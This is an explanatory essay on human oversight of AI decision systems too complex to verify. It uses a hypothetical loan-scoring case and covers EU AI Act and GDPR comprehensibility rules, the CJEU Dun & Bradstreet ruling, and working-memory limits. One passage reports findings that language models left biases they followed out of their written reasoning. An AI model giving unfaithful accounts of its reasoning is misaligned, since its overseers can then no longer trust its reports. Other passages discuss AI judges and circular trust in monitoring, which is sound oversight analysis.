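# Human oversight of AI systems too complex to verify: comprehensibility requirements and circular justification

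## Overseeing decisions that are hard to check: the basic terms

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person to monitor an automated system and to correct, override or stop it. Lenders, hospitals and courts use such systems to score people and to inform decisions about them. Some lawmakers have made oversight compulsory. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires it for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The person overseeing a system must be able to tell a sound output from an unsound one, and machine learning has made that harder. Developers choose a system's general architecture and a training procedure, which then sets the values of what may be billions of internal parameters. Often nobody, including the developers, knows how those values together turn an input into an output. An organisation may therefore use other AI systems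 for some of the checking, but someone then has to find out whether those systems can be trusted.

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a scoring model with 200 inputs, including income, existing debts, length of residence and the dates of past payments. The model refuses a woman a $9,000 car loan. A loan officer has twelve minutes to review the refusal and may overturn it. A separate language model, the explanation model, writes the reasons for the refusal. Another language model acts as an AI judge, meaning an AI model that grades or approves an AI model's output, and approves the reasons before anyone reads them. The officer's screen shows the refusal, a paragraph of reasons and a green tick to mark the judge's approval.

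### Five terms, and how they come apart

The officer provides human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a deliberate activity that an organisation explicitly assigns to someone to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, adds that the person needs fitting intentions. An officer whose bonus depends on closing files quickly might approve the refusal despite having the understanding and control to intervene.

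What the officer can do also depends on where the lender places them in the process. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, in which a person can only halt the process, from endpoint action, in which the machine does its work and a person gives the final answer, and from involved interaction, in which the two pass work back and forth. An officer who could only hold back the refusal letter would be a trivial monitor. The officer in the example acts at the endpoint because they can turn a refusal into an approval. An involved officer would correct an income figure, run the score again, and ask how an old default had affected it. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety but makes the process harder to predict.

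Verification means establishing that one particular output is right: here, that this woman's refusal is right. Validation means establishing that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. The lender's analysts might run the scoring model on several thousand old loans, compare the scores with the repayments, and conclude that it ranks borrowers well enough for car loans under $15,000. (Usage varies between fields. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, a paper on computer simulations, describes validation as the task of showing that a simulation's results appropriately reflect the thing simulated.)

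A validated model can still refuse the wrong person, for instance because a clerk dropped the last digit of her income. Verification can also succeed without validation. If the lender's policy bars loans to anyone in open bankruptcy, and the public register lists the applicant as bankrupt, the refusal is right even if the model is no more accurate than a coin toss. Validation is also limited because, as Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, there are often too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers found that CLIP would mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it, a failure that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed.

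An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output or how it behaves. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system actually does. Suppose that the paragraph on the officer's screen attributes the low score to a short credit history and high card balances, when the applicant's postcode did most to lower it. The paragraph is still an explanation, and probably a persuasive one, but it is unfaithful. This is a realistic worry. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) recounts findings by Turpin and colleagues that language models followed social biases in their reasoning but left the bias out of the reasoning they wrote down. Those models were explaining their own answers, whereas the lender's explanation model explains a score that a different model produced, so it may have even less information to work from.

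In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires only limited faithfulness from lenders. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on notices of refusal, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The invented lender could therefore comply by naming four of its 200 inputs, provided that it left out no principal reason. Human decision-makers do not obviously meet a higher standard. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when a claims examiner turns down a disability application, nobody can verify that the examiner's reasons reflect the thinking behind the denial, whereas an AI system can at least be inspected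 mechanically.

Faithfulness is a property of explanations, so it cannot exist without one, but it does not require validation or oversight. A letter may accurately report that the model based its refusal on a default that belongs to another person with the same name. That explanation would be faithful even though the refusal was wrong, and even if nobody had validated the model or was overseeing it. Oversight can also exist without any of the others, as when an officer has the authority to overturn refusals but sees only a score.

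### Why the officer may fail

Suppose now that the refusal is wrong and the officer confirms it. There are four quite different ways for this to happen.

The model's workings may be hidden. If the lender bought its scoring model from a vendor who shows customers only the score, the officer cannot find the error. The remedy is access to the workings, through a contract, a disclosure law or an inspector with the right to open the files.

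Suppose instead that the vendor hands over every parameter, input and line of code. The officer can read any part of it, but has only 3.6 seconds for each of the 200 inputs. If the inputs also modify one another, so that a high card balance counts for less when income is steady, there are 19,900 pairs to consider, even before counting combinations of three. The workings are now visible but too complex for the officer to follow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the designers of neural networks have full access to the learning process and still may not understand it, so limited access cannot be the whole problem. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, notes that developers can usually read off the parameter values and are often the first to ask for further explanation.

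Complexity is the central problem in this subject because disclosing more information, the usual answer to an inscrutable system, does not reduce it and may add to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes what "approvers" of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) have to do: assess each decision point as an expert would, follow the agent's plan, consult scattered sources and remember what the agent has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support such a load on working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. It might help to change what the person must understand, by giving it fewer parts, describing it in better-chosen units, or dividing it into steps that someone can judge separately.

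There may also be too many cases to review. At twelve minutes a file, an officer gets through forty in an eight-hour day without a break, so a lender that refuses 400 people a day needs ten officers. With only two, it must either leave 320 refusals a day unreviewed or cut each review to 2.4 minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has evidence in a usable form, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way of altering the result. The remedies here are managerial: the lender can hire more officers, review a sample, or send officers only the refusals where a mistake would do most harm.

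Finally, the officer might not recognise a right answer. Even with a short, faithful explanation and plenty of time, the officer may be unable to tell whether a person with this record is a bad risk. If the applicant is refused, nobody learns whether she would have repaid the loan. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which take less work than producing the answer, from unbounded ones, which require full competence in the subject. Looking up a bankruptcy is a bounded check, but judging creditworthiness is unbounded. The paper claims that AI is most useful for exactly those tasks that have no bounded check. A more expert reviewer may help. The lender could also test its model without relying on a reviewer's judgement, by granting a small random sample of the loans the model would refuse and tracking the repayments. This would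 help validate the model, but the results would come too late to verify this refusal.

In practice the four will often occur together, and one remedy cannot replace another. Publishing the model's parameters does not help an officer who has only 2.4 minutes, and adding ten officers does not help if none of them can judge a credit risk.

### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if there is at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at that time. The relevant elements are, roughly, the steps that matter for justifying the result. The opacity is essential if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind but later extended the idea to machine learning, where, as *Epistemic Control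 and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts, the features that a model constructs for itself may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field.

On this definition, a process is opaque only relative to a particular person. Zednik illustrates this with a loan-risk system, taken from Tomsett and colleagues, that is much like the invented one. A bank teller who enters the applicant's details has to know what sort of value belongs in each field and which output to pass on to the back office. A software engineer who maintains the system has to know about the parameters and intermediate representations that connect the inputs to the output. The teller knows far less than the engineer but may still know everything the job requires. Because the loan officer's job is to catch wrong refusals, the same system can be opaque to the officer while being clear enough to the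 teller and the engineer.

A team can sometimes understand a calculation that no single member understands. Suppose ten analysts each take 20 of the 200 inputs to a score. If every input simply adds its own amount to the score, the analysts can together understand the whole calculation. Humphreys mentions the parallel with collaborative science, where groups divide up the work and no one person understands all of it. But if the inputs interact, 18,000 of the 19,900 pairs of inputs are split between two analysts, and the team will miss those interactions unless it organises its work around them. Even then, the officer has to trust the team's account of what it found. Humphreys thought that for most simulations even a team would not be enough, since the computations are too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand in practice.

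The definition does not limit X to human beings. A checking program can recompute the applicant's score, step by step, in well under a second, so in that limited sense it can follow the process even though the officer cannot. This establishes that the scoring model followed its own parameters, but not that those parameters led to the right decision.

Beisbart objects that Humphreys never specifies which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the applicant's overall debt burden, there are few enough for a person to know them all, so the process is not opaque. If they are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that anybody needs to. Beisbart instead treats opacity as a matter of degree, based on how hard it is for people to know and understand why a method yields its outcomes. This fits the officer's situation better, because the officer needs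 to know why the score was low, not what each addition was. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) raises a different objection, that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person who wants to know. If so, training the officer would not remove that opacity.

It can still be rational to rely on an opaque system. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), look for a way to admit opacity without giving up knowledge, and people do use instruments that they could not explain. Validation can provide much of the justification. A lender may have good grounds for believing that its model works for car loans without knowing how it works, but the applicant's complaint is about one refusal rather than the model's overall performance.

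### Two linked problems

A faithful explanation of that refusal may be too large for a person to understand. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that explanations become less comprehensible as they become more accurate. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a proof that a completely faithful explanation of an AI's behaviour cannot be short if the AI performs well in a complex environment. An explanation cut to fit twelve minutes may therefore omit something, and the officer cannot tell from it whether the omission matters.

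The lender has added an AI judge to get round this, but that may only shift the question of trust to the judge. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) warns that methods by which a model checks its own outputs cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. A separate judge might do better, but if it was trained on much the same data as the explanation model, it could approve the mistakes it is meant to catch. If the lender's evidence for the judge is that it usually agrees with the explanation model, the justification is circular. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) holds that all six of the governance mechanisms it examines depend on overseers who can evaluate the systems independently, which the officer cannot do by looking at a green tick.

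## What a comprehensibility requirement asks for

A comprehensibility requirement is a rule that someone must understand something specific about a system well enough to do a particular task. A complete requirement specifies who must understand, what they must understand (the whole system, one decision, or the system's limits), what they must then be able to do, and how someone else can test whether they can do it. "Loan officers must understand the scoring model" clearly specifies only who must understand. It could mean that officers should know that the model does badly with self-employed applicants, which takes a minute to learn, or that they should be able to trace how 200 inputs combine, which may be beyond anyone.

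EU law contains at least four such rules. Three are in the AI Act, which distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The fourth is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

| Rule | Who must understand | What | To do what | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | The system's output | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | No pass mark |
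| AI Act, Article 14 | The person assigned to oversight | The system's relevant capacities and limitations, and its output | Notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, stop the system | No pass mark |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person whom a decision affects | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | Not stated in the article | No pass mark |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person whose data the system used | The procedure and principles actually applied to those data | Put a point of view and contest the decision | A court or data protection authority judges each case |

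According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, only the deployer owes the affected person an explanation, and it has to build that explanation from the instructions for use that the provider supplies under Article 13. A lender that buys its scoring model can therefore explain a refusal only as well as the vendor's instructions allow. The guide also notes that Article 86 covers decisions in which a person has the final say, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those based solely on automated processing. An applicant would rely on Article 86 if an officer had reconsidered the file, and on the GDPR if only the software had assessed it.

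Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

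Some systems may be exempt for much longer. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that if one unit of a model lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that installed a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly altered it might never come under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

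It is unclear whether a refused borrower in Europe can already invoke Article 86. The article is outside the sections that the Omnibus postponed, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right exists only where a deployer uses a high-risk system, and the Omnibus postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. The GDPR right does not depend on that classification and has applied since 2018.

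### What Article 14 leaves out

Article 14 requires less than the phrase "human oversight" might suggest. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the text adopted in 2024. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the overseer "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor how it runs, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

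The article does not require the overseer to know how the model computes its scores or why it refused a particular applicant, or to look at every output. The overseer need only "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. A loan officer who could describe automation bias but still confirmed every refusal would satisfy the literal wording of that clause.

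The article does require individual outputs to be verified in one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The legislators evidently knew how to require verification, but did not require it for other kinds of system.

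A list of capacities and limitations might fit on a page. The lender's list could record that the model ranks borrowers well for car loans under $15,000, that nobody has tested it on people with less than a year of credit history, and that it tends to underrate the self-employed. An officer can understand all of that, so the objection that regulators demand the impossible is weak against Article 14. But the list covers only the limits that somebody has already found. CLIP misidentified an apple after researchers stuck a label on it, and no list of its limitations would have included that mistake beforehand.

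### The €10 phone contract

The GDPR right belongs to the applicant herself, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what it gives her in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her a poor risk. She asked the agency for "meaningful information about the logic involved", in the GDPR's wording. The agency replied that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

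A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the agency should also disclose the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

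The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that neither the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The word "mere" matters. The Court did not forbid disclosure of the formula, and it did not rule that a company may always withhold one. It ruled that handing over a formula does not discharge the duty to explain. Nor does complexity excuse the company from that duty. The agency has to describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, in such a way that CK can understand which of her data it used. (The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how it used them.)

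Under the judgment, the Vienna court could also find a shorter explanation sufficient, in which the agency tells CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. The invented lender might write to its applicant, "We would have approved your loan if your card balances had been $2,000 lower." This is concise and may well be true, and the applicant can act on it. But the lender can vary any of 200 inputs, singly or together, and chooses which variation to report. It could mention the card balances and leave out that a different postcode would also have reversed the decision. The judgment gives a national court little help in deciding which variations an applicant should hear about.

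The company must faithfully describe what it "actually applied", which raises the problem of who can check the description. CK could hardly do so from a short explanation, and the Vienna court had thought she could do so only with the expert's list. Where a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In such disputes, the applicant and an official share the work of understanding, because she receives something she can follow and the official receives the rest. The Court assumes that the official will be able to understand it.

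### Testing whether anyone understands

To prove that its officer met Article 14, a lender would need some way to fill the fourth blank. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches at opposite ends of a range. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the officer has been trained on the system's limitations and warned about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. This is quick and cheap, but it doesn't show whether the officer learned anything from the training. In an experiment, the officer would oversee the system for a set period while researchers counted how many bad outputs the officer noticed and how many they rightly overrode. Researchers could also compare different explanations or working conditions to find which best supported the overseer.

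Suppose the lender gives its officer 200 old refusals, 20 of them with a planted mistake such as a missing digit in the applicant's income. The officer catches six of the 20 and wrongly overturns nine of the 180 sound refusals. This officer might have passed the checklist easily. It is unclear whether six out of 20 satisfies Article 14, because the Act contains no figure. The test is also small, so a catch rate of 30% on 20 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 54%. A bigger test would narrow that range but take more time, and the lender might have to repeat it whenever the vendor updated the model or a new officer started. The results for car loans might not carry over to mortgages.

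Planted mistakes also have known answers, which many real mistakes lack. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy them all, so researchers may not agree on which outputs an overseer should have caught. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, using an experiment wherever a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist with every box ticked looks clear, so it would not prompt an experiment. It would probably be better to run experiments on a random sample of deployers, including those whose paperwork is in order.

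They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always argue afterwards that its own was the best available. One reason the European Union gave for postponing the duties on high-risk systems was that the technical standards were late.

Even before the postponement, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, had questioned whether oversight works as people expect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), an EDPS technical briefing that offers no legal interpretation, disputes twelve assumptions about automated decisions. Some assume that systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected and will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. Others assume that the overseer has the authority, tools, training and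 motive to intervene, though any of these may be missing. The EDPS also rejects the idea that oversight can make up for a defective system, since an organisation that counts on its staff to catch errors may put less effort into testing.

Two of its examples involve people who had the formal power to intervene. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Many approved the notices without a proper check because internal targets rewarded volume. These officials could in principle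 have understood and corrected the notices, so a better explanation would probably have changed very little.

A comprehensibility requirement comes close to assuming that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS argues that tools for explaining AI tend to describe a system's routine behaviour and may not reveal where it breaks down, which is when the overseer is most needed. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, readable explanation. Since an explanation can evidently feel clear and still make a decision worse, a test of comprehension should measure the decisions people make, not how well they think they have understood. The EDPS still wants explanations, and holds that deployers must give affected people enough information to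 understand, review and challenge a decision.

### The argument from reasons

If comprehension is hard to test and does not guarantee good oversight, lawmakers need to justify requiring it. One argument, which fits the GDPR judgment well, has two premises.

1. Whoever makes a decision that seriously affects a person owes that person reasons.
2. Nobody has given reasons unless someone answerable for the decision understands them.

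It follows that someone answerable must understand why the decision went as it did.

The judgment supports the first premise. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the right to information is to let people express a view on an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively unless they first understand the reasons for it. The premise does not apply to every decision. Nobody owes a shopper reasons for a poor book recommendation, and a child can miss out on a school place in a fair lottery simply because their number was not drawn.

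The second premise is harder to defend. The judgment requires that the affected person understand the reasons, but does not expressly require that anyone at the company understand them. Suppose that the lender's explanation model writes the applicant a letter that she finds clear, and that no employee ever reads it. She learns that she was refused because of a default in 2023, and replies that the default belongs to another woman with the same name. Somebody now has to recognise that, if she is right, the refusal cannot stand. The GDPR provides for this by giving people in her position a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision. Another program might process her reply and even reach the right result, but no person would have accepted that she had a point or taken responsibility for the outcome.

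So the premise is plausible wherever people may challenge the reasons they receive. It requires fairly little of the person answerable for a decision, who must know what the decision depended on and therefore what would count against it. The officer can know that a default was decisive even if they cannot follow the other 199 inputs.

The conclusion is ambiguous, though, because "why the decision went as it did" can mean either what led the model to refuse or what justifies the refusal. An officer who finds the applicant on the bankruptcy register has an excellent reason to refuse her, and understands it completely, without knowing anything about the model. If reasons only had to justify the refusal, officers could supply their own and nobody would need to understand the model. The judgment rules this out for fully automated decisions, since the company has to explain what it actually applied,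 and the CFPB's commentary does something similar for American lenders. There is a good case for the restriction, because an officer with 200 facts about an applicant can almost always find something respectable to put in a letter. The bankruptcy is a real reason if it would have led the officer to refuse her anyway, but a rationalisation if the officer looked for it only because the model had already refused.

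The argument therefore supports requiring people to understand the factors that determined the model's output in this case, but not the whole system.

### Drugs, instruments and track records

A serious objection to requiring comprehensibility is that people rightly rely on many things they do not understand. The philosopher Alex London makes this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Evidence that patients got better justified these prescriptions. London argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete and precarious, so being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and confirm it by experiment. A regulator who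 insisted on an explanation might favour the treatment with the more convincing explanation over the one that cured more people.

Durán and Formanek supply a general theory to go with this, called computational reliabilism. On their account, a person is justified in believing a computation's result if the process that produced it reliably gives trustworthy results. They look for evidence of reliability in four places: tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that the model fits the thing it represents; checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions; the history of successes and failures with similar methods; and expert knowledge. Nobody has to follow the computation itself, much as a nurse can rely on a blood-glucose meter without knowing its chemistry.

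In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) apply the idea to regulation. They classify systems by whether the systems are valid, meaning reliable and consistent, and whether people can explain them. They consider an explainable system that is not yet valid unsuitable for high-stakes use, but think a valid, opaque one, such as a well-tested diagnostic tool, can still give trustworthy results. They want regulators to require validation before and after release, with independent auditors and liability for developers whose systems fail. They also argue that validation is often cheaper than explanation, and that poor explanations can lead people to trust bad advice.

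The objection is at its strongest when comprehensibility costs accuracy. Suppose that the lender's opaque model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and that a model simple enough to explain wrongly refuses 70. If the law compels the lender to switch, another 30 creditworthy people in every 1,000 lose their loans. They will receive very clear letters. It is not easy to see how one would persuade them that the letters were worth it. (The figures are invented, and on some tasks a simple model may lose little or nothing.)

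One reply is that a track record is evidence only about cases like those in the record. EDPS gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The problem is subtler in lending. Refused applicants have no repayments to record, so a lender usually has the least evidence about the people its model turns down. Medicine is better placed because a trial can assign a drug at random and observe what happens to everyone in it, and the drug's label then limits its use to similar patients. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel themselves leave the limits of validation in changing systems to future research.

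A defender of reliability can answer that understanding a model often does no better with new cases. An officer may know exactly which inputs lowered a score without knowing that the applicant resembles nobody in the test data. That seems right, and it agrees with the EDPS's doubts about explanations. In such a case, the officer needs to know the range within which the lender has tested the model. The lender establishes that range through validation, and Article 14 requires overseers to be able to understand it, so the reliability objection and Article 14 are not really opposed on this point.

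The other reply is that being right is not the same as giving reasons. Suppose the record does cover the applicant's case, and when she asks why the lender refused her, the lender answers that its model wrongly refuses only 4% of creditworthy people. That may be true, but it gives her nothing to dispute. If she is one of the 4%, she cannot show it, whereas a letter that mentioned the default would have let her point out the mistake at once. Accuracy also does not show that the grounds were acceptable. The expert in the Vienna case gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the agency might have processed. A score that relied heavily on a person's sex might predict repayment quite well and still be unfair to her.

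The defender can respond that comparing refusal rates for men and women would expose such a bias more reliably than any number of letters. That is probably true for the lender's practice as a whole, but the comparison would not tell this applicant what to correct or contest. The analogy with drugs is also weaker here, because a prescription is not a judgement about the patient and the patient can usually refuse the drug, while the applicant must be scored to get the loan.

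The weight the objection deserves therefore depends on the decision. When a hospital uses a model to look for tumours, the doctor and the patient want the same thing, and a biopsy will often show whether the model was right, so validation may be nearly all that anyone needs. When a lender refuses a loan, the two sides have different interests and nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so she has a much stronger claim to reasons that she can dispute. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel take a milder position than the objection might allow. They regard explanation as a complement to validation, and would require developers to invest in it where the costs are reasonable and the benefits to fairness, accountability and oversight are significant. They also recommend human oversight as a fallback in sensitive uses, which again requires a person who understands enough to know when to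 step in.

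## How many connected facts a person can weigh at once

An officer who has to step in when a model goes wrong must understand how the facts of a case relate to one another. Psychologists have measured how many connected facts a person can consider at once, and the limit is low enough to suggest that some automated decisions are too complex for anyone to understand.

1. In one step of reasoning, a person can relate about four variables.
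2. Some automated decisions depend on more than four variables taken together.
3. Nobody can split such a decision into smaller steps without losing what made it come out as it did.

If all of these are true, no one can follow such a decision as a whole, and neither training nor a stricter law would change that.

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as income or the length of a loan. A decision that involves many variables gets harder to check when the effect of one depends on the values of several others. If the lender's model simply gave points for each of its 200 inputs and added them up, an officer could check the total with a pencil, adding the points for one input at a time. This would be tedious, but the officer would only have to keep track of a running total, not think about all 200 inputs at once.

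### What the numbers seven and four count

George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but an item can be quite large. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA. Someone who knows the American security agencies can remember the letters as three items, CIA, FBI and NSA, instead of nine. Psychologists call a group that a person handles as a single unit a chunk. How many letters a person can hold therefore depends on what they already know.

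Nelson Cowan later put the limit at about four chunks. The earlier estimate of seven is probably too high because people can remember more by, for example, silently repeating about two seconds' worth of speech. When researchers read out digits and stop without warning, which makes this repetition difficult, people typically recall only the last three to five.

These figures describe how much a person can hold in mind, but an officer also has to reason with it. Relational complexity is the number of variables that someone must consider at once in one step of reasoning. To work out that Ann is taller than Carl, given that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, one has to relate three people. According to Hansell, Halford and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults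 four, where each thing may be a chunk. They suggest that a single limit on relating things could explain the limits on both memory and reasoning, which may be why this figure is similar to Cowan's. Among the 787 young people they tested, scores on relational tasks had a correlation of 0.48 with working memory, so the two are related but far from interchangeable. People also differ in how many things they can relate, so four is better read as a typical figure than as a constant.

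In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) concludes that working memory limits the number of temporary links, or bindings, that people can maintain, not the number of items. He showed students in Zurich between two and eight words, each in its own frame on a screen. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and the students had to pick the word that had been there. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but the wrong word was nearly always another from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had forgotten which word went where. If the same holds for loan files, an officer may well remember that a file mentions two defaults, a disputed debt and a change of address, but lose track of which default came before the move.

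### Thirty academics and some bar graphs

The most direct evidence for a limit of four comes from *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain. They tested people on statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another.

Suppose that in the lender's model, a high card balance lowers an applicant's score by 40 points if her income is irregular, but by only 10 if it is steady. Steady income reduces the penalty by 30 points, which is a two-way interaction. In a three-way interaction, that reduction might be 30 points for applicants who have been in the same job for more than two years and 5 points for everyone else, a difference of 25 points. In a four-way interaction, that 25-point difference might apply to three-year loans but disappear for six-year loans. Many readers will need to reread that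 last step, even though the numbers are simple. If each variable has two possible values, a graph of a four-way interaction needs 16 bars and a graph of a five-way interaction needs 32.

The University of Queensland's press release for the study, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), says that Halford's team gave 30 academics sets of bar graphs with incomplete descriptions of the interactions they depicted and asked them to complete the descriptions. The academics were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. One said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance, and their confidence dropped as the problems grew more complex.

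Thirty people solving one kind of puzzle provide limited evidence for a general law of human thinking, but the conditions were favourable. According to a report quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), the academics were used to interpreting this type of data, which most loan officers are not. The academics' accuracy had also begun to fall at four variables. A limit of "about four" may therefore be too high for a loan officer who has to be right nearly every time.

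In a 1998 release from the University of Queensland, Halford observed that overloaded people typically have all the knowledge and skills they need, but struggle because of the amount they must integrate in a single decision. By 2005 he had described two ways this goes wrong. The worker may be unable to continue or, more seriously, may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A supervisor will notice an officer who gets stuck much more easily than one who has reduced a complicated refusal to "short credit history", because the second officer works quickly and can give a reason for every decision.

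### Do any decisions depend on five things together?

The experiment supports the first premise, at least for relations that are new to the person. The second premise is about machines, and a large number of possible interactions is not enough to establish it. Two hundred inputs can form about 2.5 billion different groups of five, and a flexible model could in principle treat any of them as a five-way interaction. But it may get most of its accuracy from a few dozen inputs that hardly affect one another.

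An analyst can test whether five particular inputs interact as a group by taking the applicant's file, switching each input between two values, and recording the score for all 32 combinations. They then work out how much of the variation in the score remains after allowing for the effects of single inputs, pairs, threes and fours. If only two points remain and the applicant missed the cut-off by 50, the officer can safely ignore the five-way interaction, but if 20 points remain and she missed by eight, the interaction may have changed the outcome.

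The analyst still has to know which five inputs to try. A program that tested 1,000 groups of five a second would need about 29 days to test them all for one applicant, and it might find nothing important. So the second premise is plausible for some decisions by some models, but a model's size or secret workings are not enough reason to assume that it is true of a particular refusal.

### Splitting the decision into steps

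The third premise is the weakest, because people add up long columns of figures, audit company accounts and check proofs dozens of pages long without holding everything in mind at once.

One objection is that the officer can write things down. Having the facts on paper does not help much by itself, because Halford's academics had the graphs in front of them and still failed to relate the bars. But paper can also hold intermediate results. With 32 bars, one can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, then subtract those in pairs to get eight, and so on. After 31 subtractions, a single number is left, which measures the five-way interaction. Each subtraction involves only two numbers, and a spreadsheet can do them all at once. *How many variables can humans process?* describes splitting such problems as "constrained" in its abstract, which is weaker than impossible. The constraint made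 sense for a study of how much people can relate in one step, but it means the result cannot establish that people fail when they are free to take several.

The officer may be sure that the interaction lowered the applicant's score by 12 points without being able to say what the 12 points mean or whether a sensible lender would want them. "Following a decision as a whole" can mean holding all its relations in mind together, or checking every step and seeing that the steps lead to the result. The limit of four rules out the first for complex decisions. An overseer can often manage the second if they can judge each step. For example, an officer can judge whether repayments of $900 a month are too much for someone who earns $2,600. But nobody can judge whether the interaction, which is a difference between differences between differences, ought to be 12 points.

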